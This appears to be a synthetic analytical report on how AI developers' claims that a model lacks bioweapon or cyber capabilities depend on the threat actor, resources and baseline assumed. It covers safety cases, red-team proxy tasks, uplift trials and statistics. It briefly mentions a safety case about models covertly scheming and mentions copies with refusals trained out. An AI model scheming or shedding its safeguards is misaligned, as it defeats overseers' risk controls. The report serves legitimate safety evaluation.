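# Threat actor, resources and baseline in claims that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

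## What an inability claim says and what it assumes

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model lacks the capability to cause or enable a given harm, even with every safeguard removed. AI developers make such claims about the worst harms they can foresee, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and large cyber attacks. They use the claims to decide how much protection a model needs before release, since a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon does not need a filter to block such help.

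Whether a model can help someone do harm depends on the model and on three other parameters: the threat actor (who wants the help), the budget (the time, money and equipment that person has) and the baseline (what the person could use if the model did not exist). Changing any one of these can change whether the same model is dangerous, even if its test scores stay the same.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

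An inability claim usually forms part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as the alternative. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

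A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds. One sample objective from Buhl and colleagues is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. Assumptions about attackers belong in the scope, though developers may not write them down. Some safety engineers think the method creates false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does.

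*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments available to an AI developer into four kinds, and explains them with a robber and a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), able to steal the diamond but in jail (control), or free and able but law-abiding (trustworthiness). Or the owner may hire a security firm and take the manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference to credible AI advisers). With an infant, nobody has to check the locks or the robber's character, so Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold even for a model that anyone can download and alter.

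In their account the argument has six standard steps:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could bring about the feared outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on examples of the task done well.
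4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability at these tasks the system has.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good as real users, and as the system itself, at finding harmful strategies.

Nobody can safely test whether a model can build a weapon, so the red team looks for a proxy task, a harmless task that any working strategy would require. If the task really is required, a model that fails it can't carry out any of those strategies. A model that passes may still be harmless, but the developer can no longer use that task to rule the harm out.

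Clymer and colleagues illustrate the chain with terrorists who develop a biological weapon. The strategy is to ask a chatbot for a detailed set of instructions, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject. This example implies an attacker who lacks complete instructions. A trained microbiologist would more likely need help with one difficult problem in an otherwise finished plan, and questions written with a beginner in mind might not cover it.

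Google DeepMind describes much the same argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where poor performance on a suite of proxy tasks counts as evidence that a system lacks the ability to enable severe harm through misuse. The UK's AI Safety Institute has developed a template for applying this argument to cyber attacks.

The hardest step to defend is the claim that the red team matches real attackers. Clymer and colleagues admit that red teams will miss routes to harm and are unlikely to find the best scaffolding, the software that people wrap around a model to get more out of it. They propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. But they write that to argue the red team is good enough, a developer must first identify who the malicious actors might be, what resources they are likely to have,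 and how motivated they are. The threat actor and the budget are therefore premises of the argument, which is incomplete unless the developer states them.

### Thresholds, evaluations and trials

Companies mostly work with capability thresholds as a substitute for the harm itself. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company's policy calls for stronger protections. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to show that a new model fell far enough below each threshold to stay under its ordinary protections, the ASL-2 Standard. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, move up to the ASL-3 Standard and check whether the model needed ASL-4. When a model crosses one threshold, the developer therefore makes a new inability claim about the next one. Buhl and colleagues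 expected early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones on safeguards, since models that keep improving will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds.

Capability evaluations are the tests that place a model above or below a threshold. Many are sets of questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study of the companies' published reports, found that such question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are cheap to run and easy to compare, but small choices in their design can decide the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer.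 When the test's makers ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must pick out all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

A human uplift trial measures how well people do a task with an AI model's help. The researchers give some participants access to a model and others only the usual tools, such as internet search, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. The best trials assign participants at random, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the model. In one such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers assigned 76 people to the internet and 77 to large language models, over 39 sessions. The dispute is about what a person can do with a model, and a trial comes closer to measuring that than a question set, which measures what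 the model knows. But the researchers have to choose which people to test, for how long, and against what alternative.

### Who, with what, compared with what

The sentence "the model cannot help build a biological weapon" sounds complete and could appear in a press release as it stands.

Whether a model can help depends on who is using it. A student who has never worked in a laboratory may fail even with excellent advice. A biologist with a doctorate may need only one answer. A state weapons programme employs its own experts and might gain nothing from a model that would help the student a great deal.

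The actor's resources matter just as much. A person with only a free weekend and a laptop can do little even with perfect instructions, but the same person with a year, a laboratory and money for supplies may lack only the instructions. Access to the model is also a resource, since a copy with the refusals trained out of it may help with dangerous requests that the original refuses.

The model's help also has to be measured against what the person already has. A model that clearly explains textbook biology helps a person with no other source a great deal, a person with a search engine less, and a person who already has last year's model very little.

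Anthropic's 2024 policy specifies the threat actor, the actor's resources and the baseline, but its main table covers only the actor. The table sets the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A sentence in an appendix near the end of the document covers all three. Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources", assuming they have funding and up to one year to invest but "no initial specialized expertise".

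The threat actor is thus a person or group with a basic scientific education. The limit on expertise is only "initial", so an attacker who starts with none may spend much of the year acquiring some. The attacker also has "funding" of no stated amount, which could be ten thousand dollars or ten million. The policy does not define "full model access" in that passage. Under another part of the policy, Anthropic's testers should assume that attackers may get round the safeguards or steal the model, and should test versions without safety training, so "full" presumably means access to a model that does not refuse.

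The baseline is the internet of 2023. Anthropic says in a footnote that it wants to measure risk relative to the world of that year, and concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Anthropic does not specify whether the online resources include the chatbots of 2023.

Small edits to this sentence could change whether a model falls below the threshold, even though the model stays the same. If the sentence allowed a week instead of a year, many more models would fall below it, because no adviser could help a beginner finish the work in a week. If it named the year of release instead of 2023, the measured help would shrink by whatever older models already supply. If it specified doctoral biologists instead of beginners, the result could go either way, because they need less help but can use more of what they get.

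The sentence also leaves much to judgment because it does not quantify "significantly". According to a second footnote, Anthropic was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It instead kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats the comparison unchanged. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July.

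Any such claim also fixes an endpoint, the result that counts as success. The 2024 policy has two. Its table refers to making or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it, while its appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying" one. Read literally, the table requires help that extends through deployment, but the appendix requires help with only one stage, so its threshold is easier to cross. From here on, this report focuses mainly on the actor, the budget and the baseline, and discusses the endpoint where a study's choice of it changes the conclusion.

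### Why the parameters often go unstated

Developers often leave out the threat actor, resources and baseline without deciding to. A set of test questions contains no attacker, deadline or laboratory, so a developer can report a score without thinking about them until somebody has to judge whether the score is high. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is rough. Comparing the model with experts suggests very different things about who might benefit from it than comparing it with earlier models does.

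Key terms are also used inconsistently. In model reports, a "human baseline" usually means the score that people get on the same test, not the tools an attacker would otherwise use. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for such tests, note that reports may describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. "Uplift" also has several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. The same paper criticises many capability thresholds for leaving the baseline unclear by not specifying whether the humans in the comparison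 already have AI help.

A trial's recruitment and timetable determine its threat actor and resources. The 2026 biology trial has "novice" in its title, and 84% of its participants rated in the bottom third of a scale of biology experience. But 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Its threat actor is in effect a university student, often one studying biology, and its time budget is 39 sessions. The researchers report these details, but a one-sentence summary about "novices" omits them.

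Secrecy is another reason, and partly a good one, since a detailed account of a possible attack could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a guide to which results of biological safety tests to publish, places the profile of a study's participants in the public tier but reserves fully specified threat models for trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show withheld details to an independent body and publish its statement. But secrecy doesn't justify much of the silence about these three parameters. Anthropic published its attacker's schooling, the year of work and the 2023 comparison in two consecutive sentences of its appendix, and it is hard to see what an attacker could learn from them.

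A headline claim can also be broader than the argument behind it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside team's review of a published inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, so there was no human attacker to describe. The headline claim was that the "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument covered only severe harm through scheming in one setting inside the company. The reviewers advised Google DeepMind either to state that limit in the claim or to argue for the broader claim. For misuse, a checklist for cyber inability arguments in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) covers whether developers have defined their key terms and used them consistently, and whether they have allowed for attackers whose abilities change.

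An unstated parameter also makes a claim hard to refute. If a critic shows that a chemist with six months and a laboratory gets real help from a model, a developer that never named an attacker can reply that it meant a different one. Reed and colleagues searched three detailed model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for concrete results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. They found none.

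## Inability and absence of uplift are different claims

Even after naming the actor, budget, baseline and endpoint, a developer that says "the model cannot help" may mean either that the actor would almost certainly fail even with the model, or that the actor would do about as well without it. One of these claims can be true of a model when the other is false.

Let p0 be the chance that a given actor, with a given budget, succeeds using only the baseline. Let p1 be the chance that the same actor, with the same budget, succeeds using the baseline and the model together. The two claims are then:

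- Absolute inability: p1 ≤ e.
- No uplift: p1 − p0 ≤ d, or, in the version that uses a ratio, p1 ÷ p0 ≤ r.

The letters e, d and r are tolerances. The developer accepts a chance of success of up to e, an increase in that chance of up to d percentage points, or an increase by a factor of up to r.

Traditional risk management estimates in absolute terms how likely and how severe a harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI organisations increasingly rely instead on "marginal risk", the difference from a chosen baseline. Safety cases can use both approaches, and Buhl and colleagues list direct estimates of risk and comparisons with other systems as separate kinds of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) combines them in a worked example about evaluating tenders. The main argument subtracts the risk of people working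 together from the risk of people working with an AI system, and a second argument checks the result against a threshold.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer sets e at 1%, d at one percentage point and r at 1.5.

| p0 → p1 | Absolute inability (p1 at most 1%) | No uplift, by difference (at most 1 point) | No uplift, by ratio (at most 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.1% | holds | holds (0 points) | holds (1) |
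| 0.1% → 0.2% | holds | holds (0.1 points) | fails (2) |
| 40% → 41% | fails | holds (1 point) | holds (1.025) |
| 1% → 30% | fails | fails (29 points) | fails (30) |

Only the top and bottom rows have the same answer in every column. When the attacker's chance of success goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, a critic can truthfully say that the model doubled it, and the developer can truthfully reply that the attacker will still fail 998 times in a thousand. When it goes from 40% to 41%, the attacker is dangerous but was nearly as dangerous before the model existed.

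Absolute inability limits the difference p1 − p0, which cannot exceed p1 because p0 cannot be negative. A developer that has shown p1 to be at most 1% has therefore also shown that the model adds at most one percentage point, and it doesn't need a control group to measure the baseline.

The ratio has no such limit. If p0 is one in 100,000 and p1 is 1%, absolute inability holds even though the model has made success a thousand times more likely. If p0 is zero, the ratio has no finite value. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift and treats an infinite ratio as a flag for the closest scrutiny, because the model has made an incapable person capable. That is reasonable when p1 is large, but a p1 of one in a billion would raise the same flag.

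The difference between success rates with and without the model is a better guide to harm than their ratio. If a thousand people attempt an attack, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one expected success and a rise from 40% to 41% adds ten, even though the first ratio is larger (2 versus 1.025). This assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try, but a model that makes an attack look feasible might well lead more people to attempt it.

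The ratio is popular partly because it has no units, so, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, researchers can compare it across tasks scored in different ways. It may also carry over from a proxy task to the real one better than the difference between scores does. Even if beginners with a search engine score 25% on a planning exercise, nobody believes that a quarter of them could build a biological weapon, so the difference between two such scores is a poor guide to real attacks.

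### A capable model can add nothing

A claim of no uplift can be true of a very capable model, because an expert may gain little from a model that would help a student a great deal. The claim is therefore poor evidence that the model is weak, or that it would be of little help to a different actor.

The problem is worse with the ratio, because p1 cannot exceed 100% and so the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ p0. For an actor who already has a 40% chance of success, the largest possible ratio is 2.5. If the developer tolerated ratios up to 3, every model would pass, including one that made success certain.

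Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested the two claims separately in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. They had 527 people with limited training write attack plans, some with a search engine and some with an unreleased model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

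For the relative claim, the researchers looked for "material uplift", which required a statistically significant rise in a rating of at least a tenth of its range. The rise also had to appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. For the absolute claim, the researchers compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with thresholds based on known historical attempts.

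The model failed both tests in the radiological domain and passed both in the biological domain. In the chemical domain, experts gave the model-assisted plans an average chance of about 11% of causing mass casualties, which was over the absolute bar, but the study found no material uplift. Some operational ratings improved when people revised chemical plans with the model, but not by enough to satisfy the rule for material uplift. A developer could accurately describe the chemical result as either "no material uplift" or "plans likely enough to succeed to exceed our limit". The percentages are experts' guesses about written plans that nobody carried out.

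### The Claude Opus 4 planning trial

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, needed the stronger protections of the ASL-3 Standard. Part of the evidence came from a trial, described in the system card released with the model, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

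The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported the uplift as ratios, 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times is below 2.8, so the no-uplift claim appears to hold with r = 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the result was close enough to the threshold that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3". It judged that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 threshold.

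The trial's small size largely justifies this caution. The card does not specify whether ±13% is the spread between participants or a margin of error on the average. If it is the spread (a standard deviation) and each group had nine people, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ratio at about 1.8 to 3.6. This interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If ±13% is a 95% margin of error, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. The tolerance of 2.8 is well inside both intervals, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below it. For Sonnet 4, the upper end is about 2.5 on one reading and 3.0 on the other, so the trial alone is a less secure basis for clearing that model than the figure of 1.70 suggests.

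Anthropic had other reasons too. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, although it still made critical errors. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treats as positive evidence of ASL-3 capability. Anthropic also bore the burden of proof, and its policy called for the higher standard in cases of doubt.

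According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company adopted the protections as a precaution, before determining whether Opus 4 needed them, and kept open the option of withdrawing them later. This position is coherent because Anthropic uses some tests to rule a capability out and others to rule it in, and a model's results can easily do neither. Failing to establish that a model provides no uplift therefore doesn't establish that it provides uplift.

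The bars themselves are harder to defend. Epoch AI pointed out that the upper bar, five times a baseline of 25%, is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, the largest possible ratio was 4, so no model could have reached that bar. The system card also gives the bar as "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which is the same as a ratio of five if Epoch AI's best guess at the formula, the gain divided by the assisted score, is right. The lower bar was within reach, since it corresponds to an assisted score of 70%.

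An earlier version of the trial, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had an absolute threshold. Anthropic decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would be a sign of ASL-3 capability. Participants from outside the company scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. The company reported a ratio of about 2.1 and kept the model under ordinary protections. Deloitte later updated its rubric, which lowered the ratio for the same model to 1.53, a change larger than the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 tolerance.

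Every participant in the Opus 4 trial had at least one critical failure. Under a stricter endpoint that defines success as a plan without critical failures, nobody in either group succeeded, and the observed p0 and p1 are both zero. A developer could present that as inability, but ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

A model can raise the chance of completing a project by a much larger factor than it raises average scores. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must go right, and the chance of getting each step right is 25% without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of about 2.5. The chance of completing the project then rises from about one in a million to just under 1%. Absolute inability with e = 1% still barely holds, while the ratio is about ten thousand. Real projects don't consist of ten independent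 steps, and a determined attacker can retry the ones that fail, so the calculation only shows that such a gap is possible. Anthropic wrote that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks and that using a similar tolerance for them was therefore conservative. That is probably right if the trials merely leave out obstacles such as hands-on laboratory skill, but it may not be if errors compound from step to step.

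### Why a null result does not show "no uplift"

Researchers often report that a trial found "no statistically significant difference" between people with and without a model. This means the data are compatible with a true difference of zero, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. To support a no-uplift claim, the upper end of the confidence interval has to lie below the largest uplift considered acceptable.

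Suppose the tolerance d is five percentage points, and 20 people in each group attempt a task. Two succeed with the internet alone (10%) and five succeed with the model (25%). The difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +38. The interval includes zero, so the trial has found no statistically significant uplift. But it also includes a rise of 30 points, six times the tolerance, so the trial is far from showing that there is no uplift.

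Now suppose that 500 people in each group attempt the task. Without the model 50 succeed, and with it 55 do. The difference is one percentage point, with an interval from about −3 to +4.8. This result is not significant either, but the upper end of the interval is below five points, so the developer can claim no uplift at that tolerance. The interval for the ratio of the success rates extends to about 1.6, so the developer still could not make that claim with a ratio tolerance of 1.5.

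A statistically significant uplift can also be small. With 50,000 people in each group, a rise from 40% to 41% would be highly significant, yet the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase would be under two percentage points.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is a good example of reporting a null result without overselling it. In 2024 the company ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people, some using Claude and some only the internet, and saw no evidence of uplift. It wrote that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way. The tasks were basic, and even the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to improve results. The much larger 2025 laboratory trial with novices needs the same check for a ceiling effect before anyone cites it as proof of no uplift.

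Absolute inability faces its own version of this difficulty, and it gets worse as the tolerance shrinks. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a single success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out the general case for prompts that might draw a harmful output from a model. Suppose the true rate of harm is either 0.1% or half that, and 520 prompts produce no harm. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so somebody who began at even odds would now put the higher rate at 44%. For small rates, the number of clean trials needed to push that likelihood ratio down to a chosen value τ is approximately:

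n ≈ ln(1/τ) ÷ (higher rate − lower rate)

For a ratio of one in twenty, that is about 6,000 prompts. If both rates were ten times smaller, it would be 60,000. Null results are therefore weaker evidence about rarer harms, which are often the catastrophic ones. No company will recruit thousands of people to plan attacks, so a claim that e is very small has to rest on an argument about the steps of an attack rather than on counting successes.

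Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should reverse some conventions of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. When a result is not significant, they ask for an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies inside limits fixed beforehand. They also warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once can cause studies to miss real risks.

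By that standard, the rule in the Amazon study errs in the wrong direction for an inability claim. Gupta and colleagues applied a strict correction of this kind and required significance in two separate comparisons. These requirements guard against reporting uplift that isn't there, but a rating that misses significance because of noisy data is classified the same as one that the model truly left unchanged. "No material uplift" in their sense therefore does not establish "no uplift" in the sense of p1 − p0 ≤ d.

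*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes an effect. This is sensible when a company advertises a productivity gain, but it favors a company that hopes to find no effect, because a stricter test is more likely to miss a real one. The guidelines also tell researchers to report the size of an effect with its confidence interval, so readers can judge the result without relying on whether it was significant.

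*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a laboratory protocol with volunteers, recommends "description over power" and rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. Close observation can show how a model helps, for instance by changing how a beginner reacts to a mistake, and a small trial may be more useful for this than for estimating average uplift. But a developer's claim that uplift is below some limit is quantitative, and description alone cannot support it.

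### Whether anyone states a tolerance

The formulas give nothing to compare p1 with unless somebody has chosen a tolerance (e, d or r), and a sceptic can fairly object that companies do not choose one. Their policies use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for quantitative thresholds, partly because the framework relied on "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. In June 2025 Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biological evaluations.

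The objection no longer holds for every company. The 2.8 and 5 in the Opus 4 trial are numerical tolerances, and Gupta and colleagues have put a number on "material uplift". For a later trial, in which PhD-level experts planned how to reconstruct a virus, Anthropic set two warning signs in advance. The relative one was uplift of more than 2x, and the absolute one was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the assisted group. Experts using Claude Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97x and averaged 5.8 critical failures. Both results were within the limits, though 1.97 is so close to 2 that any realistic margin of error would include values above 2.

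*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how industries outside AI use numerical risk limits directly in high-stakes decisions. If the estimated risk is over the limit, the company has to add safety measures and estimate the risk again.

A narrower form of the objection still holds. Anthropic's published tolerances apply to scores on an exercise, and the company has said that its best estimates of how such scores translate into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. Epoch AI could not tell where the 2.8 and the 5 came from, and without a derivation such numbers may be little better than a qualitative description.

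Still, a developer that releases a model after a trial has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote the level down. If the upper end of the interval was a ratio of 3.6, a developer that releases the model as safe based on that trial is in effect willing to tolerate a ratio of 3.6. If the developer publishes p0, p1 and the interval, outsiders can apply their own tolerance, even when the developer has declined to name one.

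## The threat actor: novices, experts and state programmes

The chances p0 and p1 are always defined for a particular attacker, and writers on AI risk mostly place attackers in one of three tiers. A novice has at most a basic technical background and no specialist training in the relevant field. An expert has that training, usually with a doctorate or years of practice. A state programme employs experts, owns facilities and can work for years under its government's protection.

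Each of these tiers covers a wide range of skill. A retired accountant and a third-year biochemistry student are both novices, but the accountant needs far more help. Skill is also specific to a field, and a weapon requires expertise in several, so a virologist may be a novice at all the work outside the laboratory.

### How companies word the actor

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, with a different actor in each. A model reaches the High threshold if, compared with the tools of 2021, it helps novices enough that they can create known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help once it is connected to equipment.

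OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Read literally, this sets a minimum level of expertise but no maximum, so a professor of virology would qualify if the word "novice" didn't exclude them. It is also unclear which backgrounds are "relevant", such as whether a software engineer's training is relevant to growing bacteria.

Before it rewrote its policy in 2026, Anthropic gave the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in a technical subject. That includes a mathematics graduate who has never worked in a laboratory, and who might not meet OpenAI's definition. Anthropic also wrote "individuals or groups", and a group of five graduates in different subjects is a much stronger actor than any one of them.

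Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, classifies threat actors by resources instead of schooling. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm on a severe scale. A virologist with a doctorate and little money is a low-resourced actor, so the wording covers some people whom OpenAI and Anthropic would call experts. It might also leave out a wealthy amateur.

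Anthropic added a threshold for state programmes later, in version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025). It covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop such weapons (Anthropic, 2026). A later version refers to a "well-resourced team". Neither Google nor OpenAI names an actor in its main thresholds for cyber attacks. OpenAI does so in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, where the middle tier of cyber risk concerns substantial help to "small organizations".

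| Threshold | Actor named | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or the model without people | Developing a new threat, or completing the whole process alone |
| Anthropic, before the 2026 rewrite | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
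| Anthropic, added March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially better weapons development |
| Google, weapons threshold | Low to medium resourced actors | Added expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google, cyber threshold | None | High-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, middle legal tier, cyber | Small organisations | Removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations |

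OpenAI's tiers for its legal framework do not mention a model that gives experts a great deal of help with a known weapon. The lowest tier covers models that give experts minor help, even if they troubleshoot common failures and provide step-by-step guidance. The middle tier covers models that enable novices to make known weapons, and the top tier covers models that enable experts to make new ones. OpenAI might reply that a model that greatly helps experts would also help novices and so reach the middle tier anyway, but it would need evidence for this.

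OpenAI tracks a category of harm only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it could not currently be caused at that scale, at that cost, or by that threat actor. An attack that several governments could carry out today still counts as net new if a model makes it possible for a novice.

Public statements tend to omit this detail. In July 2026 Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said that the company's models had not yet reached a critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The article is about biological weapons, but a reader has to look up the company's framework to learn that the threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources. Under that definition, King's statement leaves open whether the models would help a well-funded laboratory.

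### RAND's scale of attackers

Computer security has a more exact scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND sorted the people who might try to steal an AI model into five levels of "operational capacity". OC1 covers amateur attempts, with up to $1,000 and a few days of work. OC2 is a lone professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks. OC3, which includes crime syndicates and insiders, is roughly ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million and several months. OC4 is the routine work of leading state hacking organisations, with about 100 people and $10 million. OC5 is their highest-priority work, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

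Google uses RAND's scale to decide how well to guard a model against theft. It reasons that the actors likely to gain most from help with weapons probably lack an OC3 group's ability to steal the model. This puts a rough upper limit on "low to medium resourced". But the scale measures the ability to break into a company's computers, so a university virologist could rank at OC1 while being among the world's best at growing a virus.

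### The 2024 cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote out an inability argument for cyber attacks claim by claim. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

The template begins with the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and withdraw the system if necessary. Goemans and colleagues list two weaknesses in this promise: the harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

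For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each consisting of a threat actor, a harm vector (the means of doing harm) and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software vulnerabilities to attack critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Ideally the developer also measures how well people of different skill levels do on these exercises with only an internet search. Those scores let the developer relate a model's result to actors of a particular skill level.

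Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an actor to the level of a higher tier. The claim about the non-expert therefore fails if a non-expert using the system performs like a cybersecurity apprentice or better. They name seven tiers:

| Tier | Skill | Budget and time for one operation | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise | Up to $1,000, several weeks | OC1 |
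| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, such as a data analyst's | Up to $1,000, several weeks | None given |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000, several weeks | None given |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 | None given |
| Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not defined | None given |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists; includes commercial intrusion companies | $1–10 million, several months | OC4 |
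| Well-resourced state | Significant expertise in every area | $10 million–$1 billion, years | OC5 |

The novice and the practitioner have the same budget and differ only in skill, so comparing them shows the effect of skill alone. The next budget is a thousand times larger, which leaves no obvious place for a criminal gang with $100,000. The table omits OC3, RAND's level for crime syndicates. This matters because gangs carry out many of the attacks on companies.

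In the previous section's terms, this is a no-uplift claim with a tolerance of one tier, and the tiers differ in width. A model could make a practitioner with three years' experience as good as one with ten without providing uplift under this definition, because both are practitioners. But a trivial gain, from the skill of someone with just under three years' experience to that of someone with just over three, would count as uplift.

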